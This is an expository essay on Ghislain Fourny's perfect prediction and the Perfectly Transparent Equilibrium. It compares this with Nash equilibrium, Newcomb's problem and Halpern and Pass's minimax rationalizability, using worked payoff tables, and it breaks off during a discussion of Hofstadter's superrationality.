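# Program Equilibrium and Perfect Prediction: Transparency in Every Possible World

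## Games, possible worlds and what would have happened otherwise

Program equilibrium is an idea from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Each player submits a computer program, and the programs read each other's source code before acting. They form a program equilibrium if no player could have gained by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, starts from a stronger form of openness that he calls perfect prediction, in which players are rational and know each other's strategies in every possible world, not only the actual one. Fourny holds that program equilibrium does not assume this much.

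When two programs can read each other's code, perhaps nothing about how they will act is hidden. But the code settles only what each program does when it meets the other, not what the second player would have submitted if the first had submitted something else. Stating that kind of question exactly takes a little game theory and a little modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity.

### Two tests for an outcome

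A game in normal form consists of a finite set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every strategy profile. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player, and so one outcome of the game. The players choose once and simultaneously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), simultaneity here concerns information rather than timing, so two people who move an hour apart still choose simultaneously if the second moves without knowing what the first did.

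Fourny adds some restrictions. Players use pure strategies, meaning that each picks one strategy without randomising. Payoffs are ordinal, meaning that they only rank outcomes, so a step from 1 to 2 means the same as a step from 1 to 1,000. There are no ties, so no player is indifferent between two different outcomes.

The prisoner's dilemma satisfies all of this. Two players each cooperate or defect, and in each cell below the row player's payoff comes first.

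| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile at which no player would do better by a unilateral deviation, that is, by changing strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. Write σᵢ for player i's strategy and σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

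uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

There is a weaker test, which asks only what players can secure for themselves. The maximin payoff is the best payoff a player can guarantee by fixing a strategy first, whatever the others then do:

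max over τᵢ of ( min over τ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) ).

Cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so each player's maximin payoff is 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their maximin payoff. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are individually rational, but the other two outcomes are not, because the lone cooperator gets 0. Every Nash equilibrium is individually rational, since a best reply to the others' strategies gives at least as high a payoff as the maximin strategy would against them. The converse is false, because mutual cooperation is individually rational but not a Nash equilibrium.

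A warning about names is in order, because many authors call the maximin payoff a "minimax". The minmax payoff, as the term is used here, is a different quantity: the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies optimally to their fixed choice. In the prisoner's dilemma it is also 1. In matching pennies the two come apart. Each player shows one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. A player who must fix a side first can guarantee nothing better than losing, while a player who replies always wins. (Matching pennies has ties, so it falls outside Fourny's theory anyway.)

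### Worlds, knowledge and the closest alternative

A possible world is a complete way the game could go, including what each player does and knows. It contains more information than a strategy profile, because the players may choose the same strategies in two worlds but know different things in each. An event, such as "the column player defects", is the set of worlds in which it happens.

In each world, each player has a set of worlds that he or she cannot rule out, and knows an event if it happens in all of them. Suppose there are four worlds, one for each cell of the prisoner's dilemma, and the row player knows only his own choice. In the world where both cooperate, he cannot rule out the world where he cooperates and the column player defects, so he knows that he cooperates but not what she does. If he could rule out every world except the actual one, he would also know her strategy. Knowledge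 requires the actual world to be in the set. If the set might leave it out, Fourny speaks of belief, since the player could be wrong.

This covers only worlds that the player has not excluded, which is not enough to judge a choice. A row player who knows that he cooperates has excluded every world in which he defects, but to judge whether he chose well, he must ask how he would have done in one of those worlds.

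To describe what would have happened otherwise, game theorists borrow from the philosopher David Lewis, who ordered alternative worlds by how close they are to the actual one. The closest-state function f takes a world w and a supposition A, and returns the world closest to w in which A is true. The statement "if A were true, B would be true", written A > B, holds at w exactly when B is true at f(w, A). If A is already true at w, then f(w, A) is w itself. Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, stresses that this is very different from the "if ... then" of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. Under that rule, anyone who cooperates could truthfully say that if they defect, they will get a million.

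Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, adapted the closest-world function to games. Their version takes a world, a player i and a strategy τᵢ, and must return a world in which i plays τᵢ. If i already plays τᵢ in the original world, it must return that same world. When i switches strategy, these conditions allow the other players' strategies to change too. Halpern and Pass note that earlier game theorists who used counterfactuals had considered only models in which the others' strategies stay the same in the closest world.

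### The counterfactual inside Nash equilibrium

That habit matches an assumption that is easy to miss in the definition of Nash equilibrium, because the formula contains no "would". When players know which profile they are in, player i counts as rational at a world if i's payoff there is at least as high as in the closest world where i plays τᵢ, for every alternative τᵢ. This yields the Nash condition only if everyone else's strategy stays the same in that closest world. In Fourny's example, a player called Mary reasons that if she had picked another strategy, the others would still have picked theirs. Her claim is about a world that did not occur, and it cannot be confirmed from a payoff table.

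In *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018), Fourny gives an example of an alternative claim that would justify cooperation: "If I were to defect, the opponent would defect as well." The next table shows the row player's payoff at each outcome and what he would have got by switching under each of two closest-state functions. The first function keeps the column player's strategy fixed, and the second changes it to match his new one.

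| Actual outcome (row, column) | Row's actual payoff | Had he switched, column fixed | Had he switched, column matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| defect, cooperate | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the column player's action is held fixed, defecting is rational for the row player and cooperating is not, whatever she does. If she would match his action, he is rational at mutual cooperation and irrational at mutual defection. The same holds for her by symmetry. A player who cooperates alone is irrational under both functions, so under matching, mutual cooperation is the only outcome at which both players are rational, even though the payoffs have not changed. The last column simply assumes that she would match him, and nothing so far justifies that assumption.

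The lone cooperator is irrational under every closest-state function, because he defects in whichever world the function picks, and defecting gives him at least 1. This explains why individual rationality is the weaker test. An outcome that fails it cannot be rational for everyone on any view of what would have happened otherwise. An outcome that passes is rational for everyone under at least one function, namely one that picks a world in which the others respond to a deviation with whatever hurts the deviator most. Fourny cites it as a known result that rationality and knowledge of strategies, with every deviation left open, amount to individual rationality. Individual rationality does not require that the others would themselves be rational to respond in that way.

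### Newcomb's problem

The thought experiment that philosophers use to argue about closest worlds has only one chooser. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if itforecasts that she will take that box alone. In Fourny's version, the predictor has been right in all thousand games played so far.

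| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that in each column, whatever the forecast was, they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking only the opaque box is based on just the cells in which the forecast is right, where she gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

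Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, trace the disagreement to the different closest-state functions that the two sides assume. Someone who takes both boxes and receives $1,000 agrees that the forecast was right, but holds that it would have been the same, and so wrong, had she taken one box, leaving her with nothing. Someone who takes one box and receives the million holds that the forecast would have changed had she taken both, leaving her with $1,000. Each maximises her payoff given the function she assumes. The predictor's record of a thousand correct forecasts is compatible with both functions, because it covers only choices people actually made, so on this account the problem as stated is underspecified.

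People who take both boxes object that the money is already either in the box or not, and nothing the player does now can change that. Fourny agrees that the choice doesn't cause the money to be there. But he argues, following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, that two events can depend on each other counterfactually even if neither causes the other, for instance when they share a common cause. Lewis called conditionals that run from a later event to an earlier one "backtracking", and set them aside when he defined causation.

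A defender of taking both boxes can accept that backtracking conditionals are sometimes true and still deny that they should guide a choice. Lewis's own measure of distance also supports her. As Fourny reports it, worlds are closer the more of spacetime they share, and a world with the same forecast and a different choice shares the whole past with the actual one. So Fourny keeps Lewis's function but not his way of ranking worlds. That is legitimate, but it means the case for taking one box must rest on the assumption that the forecast is right in every world, not on the general theory of counterfactuals.

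### A third decision theory?

Fourny calls the view that the forecast would have changed "Non-Nashian Decision Theory". Dupuy had proposed the name "Counterfactual Decision Theory", which has the same initials as causal decision theory. To compare the view with its rivals, Fourny computes expected payoffs in dollars, so the size of the payoffs matters here, not just their order. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box.

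| Theory | Weight on finding the million | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Probability that it would be there if she chose so, assumed equal to p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Evidential | Probability that it is there, given that she chooses so | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Non-Nashian | Probability that it would be there if she chose so, with the forecast always right | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

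Fourny's approach and causal decision theory both weigh outcomes by the probability of a "would" statement. Causal decision theorists also assume that a free choice makes no counterfactual difference to anything outside its future, and Fourny drops that assumption. In *Contingent free choice* he describes his approach as causal decision theory with a weaker notion of free choice, in which the agent could have acted otherwise, but the forecast would then have been different too.

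Fourny also claims that the view differs from evidential decision theory, which is more contestable. The two give identical figures in Newcomb's problem, so the problem cannot separate them. Fourny argues that the reasoning differs because correlation is symmetric, while counterfactual dependence need not be, and he holds that taking one box is more than evidence about the forecast. He suggests imagining that the agent cannot tell whether she is really choosing or is a simulation run by the predictor. This does not help him much, because if she may be the simulation, her choice may cause the forecast, and a causal decision theorist then also has a reason to take one box. His earlier paper with colleagues also fits poorly with this argument, since it equates counterfactual dependence with statistical dependence, once events and decisions are treated as random variables, and calls the relation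 symmetrical.

Fourny's better argument concerns which worlds each theory can use. As he describes them, evidential decision theorists consider only worlds that the agent has not ruled out. Suppose she already knows that she will take one box. Taking both then has probability zero for her, and a probability conditional on her taking both is undefined under the usual definition, which divides by the probability of that event. The closest-state function still returns a world in which she takes both. An evidential theorist can answer that a person who is still deliberating has not yet ruled anything out, which seems fair for Newcomb's agent. That answer is much harder to defend in the games Fourny cares about, where the players know the outcome from the start.

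Dropping the independence assumption is not enough to determine how to play. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's policy determines what the forecast would have been. The prisoner's dilemma has no such policy for the column player, and the two conditions of Halpern and Pass allow any answer about what that player would have done. Another assumption has to replace the one that the others would have acted the same way. Perfect prediction is one candidate, and Fourny acknowledges that there are weaker ones.

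## Rationality and knowledge of strategies in every possible world

Perfect prediction assumes that, in every possible world, every player is rational (necessary rationality) and knows all the strategies played (necessary knowledge of strategies). Fourny takes both assumptions from Dupuy, who set them out in papers from 1992 and 2000 and used the term "essential prediction".

### Dupuy's account of prediction

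Dupuy's idea is easiest to see when one player moves before the other. In an example from Fourny and colleagues, Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Game theorists usually solve such a game by starting with the last move. Mary would cheat if Peter trusted her, so he does not trust her, and both get 0.

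In that analysis, Mary treats Peter's trust as a settled fact by the time she moves. On Dupuy's account, she instead supposes that Peter has predicted her choice and would have predicted the other one had she made it. If she were to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and refused to trust her, leaving her no chance to cheat. Cooperation is the only choice he can both foresee and make possible, so he trusts her, she cooperates, and both get 1. Dupuy also drew a Kantian moral rule from this, that one should never do what one could not have done if others had anticipated it.

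Dupuy calls the usual picture "occurring time" and his own "projected time". In occurring time, Peter imagines a Mary whom he has trusted. That Mary cannot know the full solution of the game, because in the solution he does not trust her. In projected time, everyone knows the outcome and the reasoning behind it, whatever the outcome is. The players look for a fixed point, an outcome that they would still bring about after everyone had predicted it.

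A game in normal form has no earlier move that a prediction could have changed. Fourny says the prediction happens "in another room" rather than in the past. Each player works out what the other will do from shared premises, and would still have been right if the outcome had been different.

### What common knowledge leaves out

One assumption is that if the players reach an outcome σ, everyone knows in advance that they will, and if they had reached τ instead, everyone would have known that in advance. The other is that if a player had picked a different strategy, all the players, including that one, would still have been rational.

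Game theorists more often assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An event is common knowledge if it happens in every world that can be reached from the actual world by a chain of steps, where each step goes from one world to another that some player in the first cannot rule out.

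Necessary rationality implies common knowledge of rationality, because an event that happens in every world also happens in every world reached by a chain of worlds the players consider possible. The converse is false, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose there are four worlds, one for each cell of the payoff table, that both players always know which world they are in, and that each player's strategy stays fixed when the other switches. At mutual defection both players are rational, and their rationality is common knowledge because neither considers any other world possible. Yet in the closest world where the row player cooperates, he is irrational, because he gets 0 when he could have had 1 by defecting. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't require him to be rational in that world, although he must consider it to judge whether he was right to defect.

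Knowledge of strategies is limited in the same way. Both players may know that both will defect, and know that they know it, but it doesn't follow that the column player would have known the row player's strategy if he had cooperated. She might still have thought he was defecting.

*Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (Frahm, 2016) illustrates this with a shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of three shells. A player convinced that the ball is under the left shell may happen to be right, but she would have believed the same thing if the ball had been under the middle shell. Frahm calls a player "cognizant" only if her opinion would have been correct wherever the ball was hidden. Necessary knowledge of strategies requires every player to be cognizant, in this sense, of every other player's strategy.

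### The prisoner's dilemma, premise by premise

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that perfectly logical players in a symmetric game must reason alike and therefore choose alike, so here they only have to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Fourny reaches cooperation without relying on symmetry, so his argument can extend to other games.

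Fourny begins with the outcomes in which only one player defects. A row player who knowingly cooperates alone is irrational, as before, because defecting would have given him at least 1 whatever the column player did. To exclude that outcome, Fourny needs to assume only that the row player is rational and knows the column player's strategy in that world. Both assumptions are necessary, because an irrational player might cooperate anyway, and a rational one might cooperate if he wrongly expected her to cooperate and believed that she would match whatever he did. By the same reasoning, the column player never cooperates alone.

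Nothing so far counts against mutual defection, which is rational or not depending on what the other player would have done. To settle that, Fourny uses both assumptions in a world that did not occur:

1. The row player defects and knows that the outcome is mutual defection, so he gets 1.
2. If he had cooperated, he would have known the resulting outcome.
3. If he had cooperated, he would have been rational.
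4. A rational player who knows the outcome never cooperates alone.
5. So if he had cooperated, the column player would have cooperated too, and he would have got 2.
6. So he is not rational to defect.

Necessary knowledge of strategies supplies premise 2, and necessary rationality supplies premise 3. Without premise 3, the row player might have cooperated by mistake while the column player still defected. He would then have got 0, and defecting would have been the right choice. Without premise 2, he might have cooperated rationally because he falsely believed that she would cooperate, with the same result.

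Premise 3 is the premise most open to dispute. In step 5 the column player changes from defecting to cooperating because the row player would otherwise have been irrational, not because of her own preferences. A follower of Nash will object that this reasoning is backwards. If cooperating is a mistake, then the row player makes a mistake in any world where he cooperates, and there is no need to change the column player's strategy to make him rational. Fourny has no independent argument against this objection. He assumes that rationality holds in every world and works out what follows.

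Showing that defecting is irrational does not show that cooperating is rational, because each choice is compared with its own closest world, and a player might have reason to regret either one. Fourny therefore argues separately that cooperating is rational. Suppose the row player cooperates and knows that the outcome is mutual cooperation, which gives him 2. If he had defected, the column player would still have been rational and would have known the outcome. She would therefore have defected rather than cooperate alone, and he would have got 1. So it is rational for him to cooperate, and the same argument with the roles exchanged shows that it is rational for her.

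This time the argument depends on the rationality and knowledge of the player who did not deviate. If she had lacked either, she might have kept cooperating, in which case he would have got 3 by deviating and mutual cooperation would not have been rational for him.

In this last argument, Fourny compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, even though he has just shown that mutual defection is impossible under his assumptions. No possible world is left in which the row player defects, so the closest-state function should have nothing to return.

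The same problem arises beyond the prisoner's dilemma, in any finite game without ties where some player has at least two strategies. Suppose everyone is rational and knows the strategies in every world that the closest-state function can return. If that player switches strategy, his payoff must fall, because he was rational before the switch and is never indifferent between two outcomes. He is also rational in the new world, so if he switches back, his payoff must fall again. Repeated switching would therefore lower his payoff forever, which is impossible because a finite game has only finitely many payoffs. So the two assumptions, taken literally, cannot both hold in every world that the players consult. In *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, Fourny responds by adding logically impossible worlds and letting the players' powers of reasoning weaken with each supposed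 deviation. The short argument above for cooperation depends on whether that repair is sound.

### Translucent players

Halpern and Pass assume less than Fourny about what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. They call players translucent if one player's change of strategy may affect what the others do. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. Each firm's board discusses the decision in private, but each firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue as well. A firm that plans to sue expects to gain r and lose εp. If εp is greater than r, neither firm sues, even if a leak is unlikely.

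To describe what rational players would do in such settings, Halpern and Pass define common counterfactual belief of rationality. It holds when everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would be rational even if he himself switched strategies, everyone believes that the others would hold that same belief if he switched, and so on. The definition does not require a player to believe, at any level, that he himself would have been rational after switching. Halpern and Pass omit this requirement deliberately because they see no reason for a player to believe it, and they note that he could believe it only if every one of his strategies were rational given his beliefs.

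Halpern and Pass leave out premise 3 of Fourny's argument, and without it mutual defection stands. Suppose the row player defects and believes that the column player would have defected even if he had cooperated. Had he cooperated, she would have got 3, her best possible payoff, so she would have been rational. Only he would have been irrational, which Halpern and Pass allow. Adding that she would have known his strategy makes no difference, since she would still have defected.

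Halpern and Pass prove that a simple elimination rule identifies the strategies that players can choose under common counterfactual belief of rationality. A strategy σᵢ is minimax dominated if player i has another strategy τᵢ whose worst payoff is better than the best payoff from σᵢ:

min over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) > max over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

The minimax rationalizable strategies are those that survive repeated deletion of minimax dominated strategies, with the best and worst payoffs recalculated after each round using only the strategies that remain. The order of deletion does not affect the result. Minimax domination is a much stronger condition than ordinary domination, which compares two strategies against the same choices by the other players. If those choices may change with the player's own, a strategy can be ruled out under every belief only when its best payoff is lower than another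 strategy's worst payoff.

In one of their examples, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one receives an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 never yields more than 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so the rule deletes 1. Announcing 2 then yields at most 2, while any higher number yields at least 2.5, so the rule deletes 2. After k − 1 rounds, only k is left. The rule deletes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1.

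If the players also know which strategies are actually played, the possible outcomes are those that are individually rational in the game made up of the surviving strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are the same two outcomes that are possible under ordinary common belief of rationality. Under that ordinary assumption, the players' beliefs about rationality concern only worlds they have not ruled out.

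| Assumptions in the prisoner's dilemma | Outcomes that remain |
|---|---|
| Rationality and knowledge of strategies, with the other player's strategy fixed | Mutual defection |
| Common belief of rationality and knowledge of strategies, with any closest-state function | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
| Common counterfactual belief of rationality and knowledge of strategies | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
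| Perfect prediction | Mutual cooperation |

Fourny describes necessary rationality as the stronger assumption, and it is stronger as a statement about who would have been rational. Even so, outcomes of perfect prediction are usually, but not always, minimax rationalizable. Fourny ran both eliminations on 12 million games with two players and three strategies each. About 9 million had an outcome that survives under perfect prediction, and in a little over 8,000 of these, that outcome was not minimax rationalizable.

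The exceptions arise because Halpern and Pass delete whole strategies, whereas Fourny excludes single outcomes. Halpern and Pass may delete a strategy because another looks better in every case, even though Fourny has already excluded the outcomes that made the other look better. The exceptions could not occur if Fourny's players were rational in every world that the closest-state function returns, because common counterfactual belief of rationality would then follow. They therefore result from the problem of missing worlds.

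### Knowing a strategy and choosing independently of it

Frahm argues that players who know each other's strategies cannot also choose independently. He is criticizing a 1987 model in which the economist Robert Aumann assumed both knowledge and independence. Frahm asks why a column player who knows what the row player will do should keep her own action the same when his changes.

Frahm pictures two prisoners sitting with their lawyer, who will announce their decisions in court. Each can hear the other's decision and revise his own before it becomes final. If each denies the crime as long as the other does, and confesses otherwise, neither can betray the other, and both deny it. Without the lawyer, neither can check what the other will actually do, so Frahm expects both to confess, even if they talk beforehand.

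If Frahm is right, the objection is a bigger problem for Nash equilibrium than for perfect prediction. Fourny has already dropped the assumption that players choose independently, but anyone who explains a Nash equilibrium by saying that the players know each other's strategies would have to explain why those strategies stay fixed when someone deviates.

But knowledge and independence are logically compatible. In the four-world example above, both players know all the strategies in every world, and each player's strategy stays fixed when the other switches. A player can know that the other has changed strategy and see no reason to change her own, as when a player in the prisoner's dilemma prefers to defect against either choice.

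Frahm's own discussion supports this. He allows that even with a lawyer, both prisoners may be determined to confess whatever the other does, and he counts the result as rational. He sets it aside because he also expects the players to be rational as a group, which rules out any outcome that both like less than another. Fourny does not require group rationality. In his argument, knowledge rules out independence only when combined with the assumption that everyone is rational in every world. If the column player's defection stayed fixed when the row player switched to cooperating, the row player would be cooperating alone in that world, and so would be irrational there.

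Under dependent choice, where each player's strategy depends on the other's, there may be no pair of strategies that fits both players' ways of responding. Suppose one player always wants to match the other, who always wants to differ. For any pair of strategies, one of them would have chosen differently. Frahm accepts that some ways of responding to each other are inconsistent and leave a game with no solution.

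In Fourny's account, the players deduce the outcome from shared premises rather than responding to each other. He proves that at most one outcome can survive this deduction, so there may be none for them to predict. If one does survive, each player can know the other's strategy without telepathy and without the other having moved first.

### Is it enough to believe in it?

Fourny himself calls it "outrageously unrealistic" to assume that players know all the strategies in every possible world. He relies on Dupuy's reply that perfect prediction need not be true, as long as the players believe in it. People act on their beliefs, so players who are convinced that everyone is rational and would have predicted correctly in every world will choose as if that were true.

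Fourny gives some examples of whom this might describe. Someone who feels transparent to others is less likely to betray them. Young children often lie badly, and he suggests that they may assume everyone knows what they know. He also argues that perfect prediction is simpler for a player than the usual assumptions, because the player doesn't have to track who knows what about whom, though this simplicity may only make it easier to believe, not more likely to be true.

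Dupuy's reply shows that a row player who believes in perfect prediction has a reason to cooperate, even if his belief is wrong. But it accounts for the outcome only if both players share the belief. If the column player thinks in Nash's way, she defects and the row player gets 0. This is the first outcome that Fourny excludes, and the row player reaches it while acting rationally on what he believes.

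Suppose both players hold this belief. Both cooperate, and each has predicted the other correctly. Holding the belief therefore makes it true about what they actually do, but not about what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. The column player cooperates because she has deduced that both will. If the row player had defected anyway, she would presumably have made the same deduction and cooperated, and he would have got 3.

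A follower of Hofstadter can answer that one player would have defected only if the reasoning both players share had led to defection, in which case the other would have defected too. That is plausible for two perfect reasoners, but not for two people who merely believe they are. They will not discover their error by playing the game, because as long as both cooperate, neither learns what would have happened if they had defected. The arrangement may last a long time, but a player who begins to doubt it has a good reason to defect.

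Fourny also suggests that players stuck in a bad equilibrium could sign a binding contract to act as if they believed in perfect prediction. This would work, but only because the contract binds them. Players who can bind themselves don't need to believe anything about other worlds, and the theory only helps them decide which outcome to write into the contract.

The reply also leaves open why anyone should hold the belief. Frahm considers two prisoners without lawyers, each convinced that the other will deny the crime if and only if he does. They cooperate, which is rational given their beliefs. Frahm finds the case implausible because he sees no reason for either to be so confident. With other beliefs, equally rational prisoners would both confess. A prisoner with a lawyer has some grounds for confidence, since he can hear the other's answer and change his own before either counts.

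## The Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium

Players who believe in perfect prediction still have to work out which outcome is predicted. In the prisoner's dilemma, Fourny first excluded the outcomes in which only one player defects, and then used their absence to exclude mutual defection. He extends this reasoning to every finite game without ties. In each round, he recalculates the maximin payoffs from the outcomes that remain and deletes those that are not individually rational. If a single outcome survives every round, it is the game's Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, or PTE.

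### The elimination

Let S₀ contain all the outcomes of the game, and let Sₖ contain those that survive k rounds. Round k has three steps:

1. For each strategy of player i that still has an outcome in Sₖ₋₁, find i's worst payoff among those outcomes.
2. Take the best of these worst payoffs as i's threshold, and do the same for every other player.
3. Keep the outcomes that give every player at least his or her threshold, and delete the rest.

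In symbols,

Sₖ = { σ : for every player i, uᵢ(σ) ≥ max over τᵢ of ( min over τ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) ) },

where the minimum runs only over outcomes (τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) in Sₖ₋₁, and the maximum only over strategies τᵢ that have at least one such outcome.

In the first round, the thresholds are the ordinary maximin payoffs, so S₁ is the set of individually rational outcomes. In later rounds, the thresholds can rise but not fall, because every outcome in Sₖ₋₁ gives each player at least the previous threshold. An outcome eliminated in one round therefore remains eliminated in all later rounds.

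A small game shows the procedure at work.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

The row player can guarantee 1 by playing Top, and the column player can guarantee 1 by playing Right, so each starts with a threshold of 1. This eliminates both bottom outcomes, because Bottom Left gives the column player 0 and Bottom Right gives the row player 0. In the second round, only Top remains for the row player, and his threshold stays at 1. The column player now gets 3 from Left and 2 from Right, so her threshold rises to 3, which leaves only Top Left.

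The row player has to ignore Bottom in the second round because it has no outcomes left. Fourny points out that the minimum over an empty set would otherwise count as plus infinity, and no outcome could reach that threshold.

It also matters that all failing outcomes are deleted at once. If only the bottom right outcome is deleted at first, Bottom seems to guarantee the row player 3, the column player's threshold is 2, and none of the three remaining outcomes meets both thresholds. But the row player could not have counted on that 3, because the column player would have had to accept 0 when she could guarantee herself 1. The order of deletion can therefore affect whether a game has a PTE, though it doesn't affect minimax rationalizability.

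If Sₖ₋₁ is empty, no strategy is left to take a maximum over, so Sₖ must be defined as empty too. Defining the maximum of an empty set as minus infinity, as is often done, would let every outcome pass, and the whole game would return in the next round.

### Why at most one outcome survives

If two or more outcomes remain, they differ in at least one player's strategy, so that player has at least two strategies with surviving outcomes. Each of these strategies has its own worst surviving outcome, and without ties, the player's payoffs from these outcomes differ. The player's threshold is the highest of these worst payoffs, so the worst outcome of every other strategy falls below it and is eliminated. Each round therefore removes at least one outcome until one or none remains. If one remains, each player's threshold equals their payoff from it, so it is never eliminated. A game with nine outcomes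 needs at most eight rounds.

The procedure can get stuck when payoffs are tied. In matching pennies, every strategy has a losing outcome, so each player's threshold is the payoff from losing, and none of the four outcomes is ever eliminated. Fourny suggests breaking ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs. In one of his examples, two people want to eat together and both prefer pizza to sushi, but they get nothing if they choose differently. The PTE is for both to choose pizza, however the noise ranks the two outcomes in which they choose differently.

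In matching pennies, though, the noise can determine who wins. Suppose the row player wins if the sides match, slightly prefers winning on heads to winning on tails, and slightly prefers losing with tails to losing with heads. If the column player minds losing on heads more than losing on tails, then in the PTE he shows tails and she shows heads, so she wins. If she minds losing on tails more, both show heads and he wins. A game with ties may therefore have no single answer that holds regardless of the noise.

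The PTE is also Pareto optimal because it is unique, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. If another outcome were at least as good as the PTE for every player, it would pass every threshold that the PTE passes. Both would then survive, which contradicts uniqueness.

Pareto optimality doesn't make an outcome fair. In the small game above, the row player gets only 1, which he could have guaranteed himself, while the column player gets her best payoff. Fourny also notes that a PTE can leave one player better off and another worse off than a Nash equilibrium of the same game.

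### A dominant strategy that nobody plays

Sometimes the PTE is better than the Nash equilibrium for every player, even when the players' positions are quite different. Felipe Sulser found the next game by searching a large sample of games for his master's thesis at ETH Zurich. The row player chooses D, E or F, and the column player chooses A, B or C.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
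|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Row plays E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Row plays F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

F is the row player's best reply to every column, and C is the column player's best reply to F. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (F, C), with payoffs (5, 6), while the elimination ends at a different outcome.

| Round | Row's worst surviving payoffs | Column's worst surviving payoffs | Thresholds | Outcomes that survive |
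|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D: 1, E: 0, F: 5 | A: 0, B: 2, C: 3 | 5, 3 | (6, 8), (8, 5), (5, 6) |
| 2 | D: 6, F: 5 | A: 8, B: 5, C: 6 | 6, 8 | (6, 8) |

Unlike in a Nash analysis, the row player cannot count on collecting 7 by switching from D to F. He would get 7 only if the column player stuck to A and accepted 0, but she can guarantee herself at least 3 by playing C. The first round therefore removes that outcome, and F can then lead only to 8 or 5.

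The row player keeps D because F guarantees him only 5, but F might have given him 8. A strategy survives a round if no other strategy guarantees more, even if another would have given more. The row player would therefore regret choosing D if he thought that the column player would have answered F with B.

The second round removes that possibility too, because the column player would not accept 5 at F and B when she could have chosen A, whose only remaining outcome gives her 8. This round also eliminates the Nash equilibrium, since both players do better at (6, 8). F then has no outcome left to compare with D. Whether players can still reason about such a choice depends on the possible-worlds model behind the rounds.

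### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both.

| | Column goes straight | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes straight** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Swerving guarantees a driver at least 1, so the first thresholds are (1, 1), which eliminates the crash. Going straight now has only one surviving outcome, which gives 3, while swerving can still give as little as 1, so the second thresholds are (3, 3). No outcome gives both drivers 3, so all remaining outcomes are eliminated and Chicken has no PTE.

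In the second round, if the row driver swerves, he can argue that had he gone straight, the column driver would have swerved, because rational players who know each other's strategies never crash. He would then have got 3, so he was irrational to swerve. The same argument applies to the column driver. At least one of them swerves in every outcome except the crash, so no outcome remains in which both are rational.

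The ordinary theory has the opposite problem. Chicken has two Nash equilibria, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the payoffs don't determine which driver does which.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter's argument that perfectly logical players must choose alike gives an answer in Chicken. In a column first published in *Scientific American* in 1983, Hofstadter (1985) called such players superrational. He did not think that one player's choice causes another's. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he calls his argument "simply a statement of faith that reasoning is universal".

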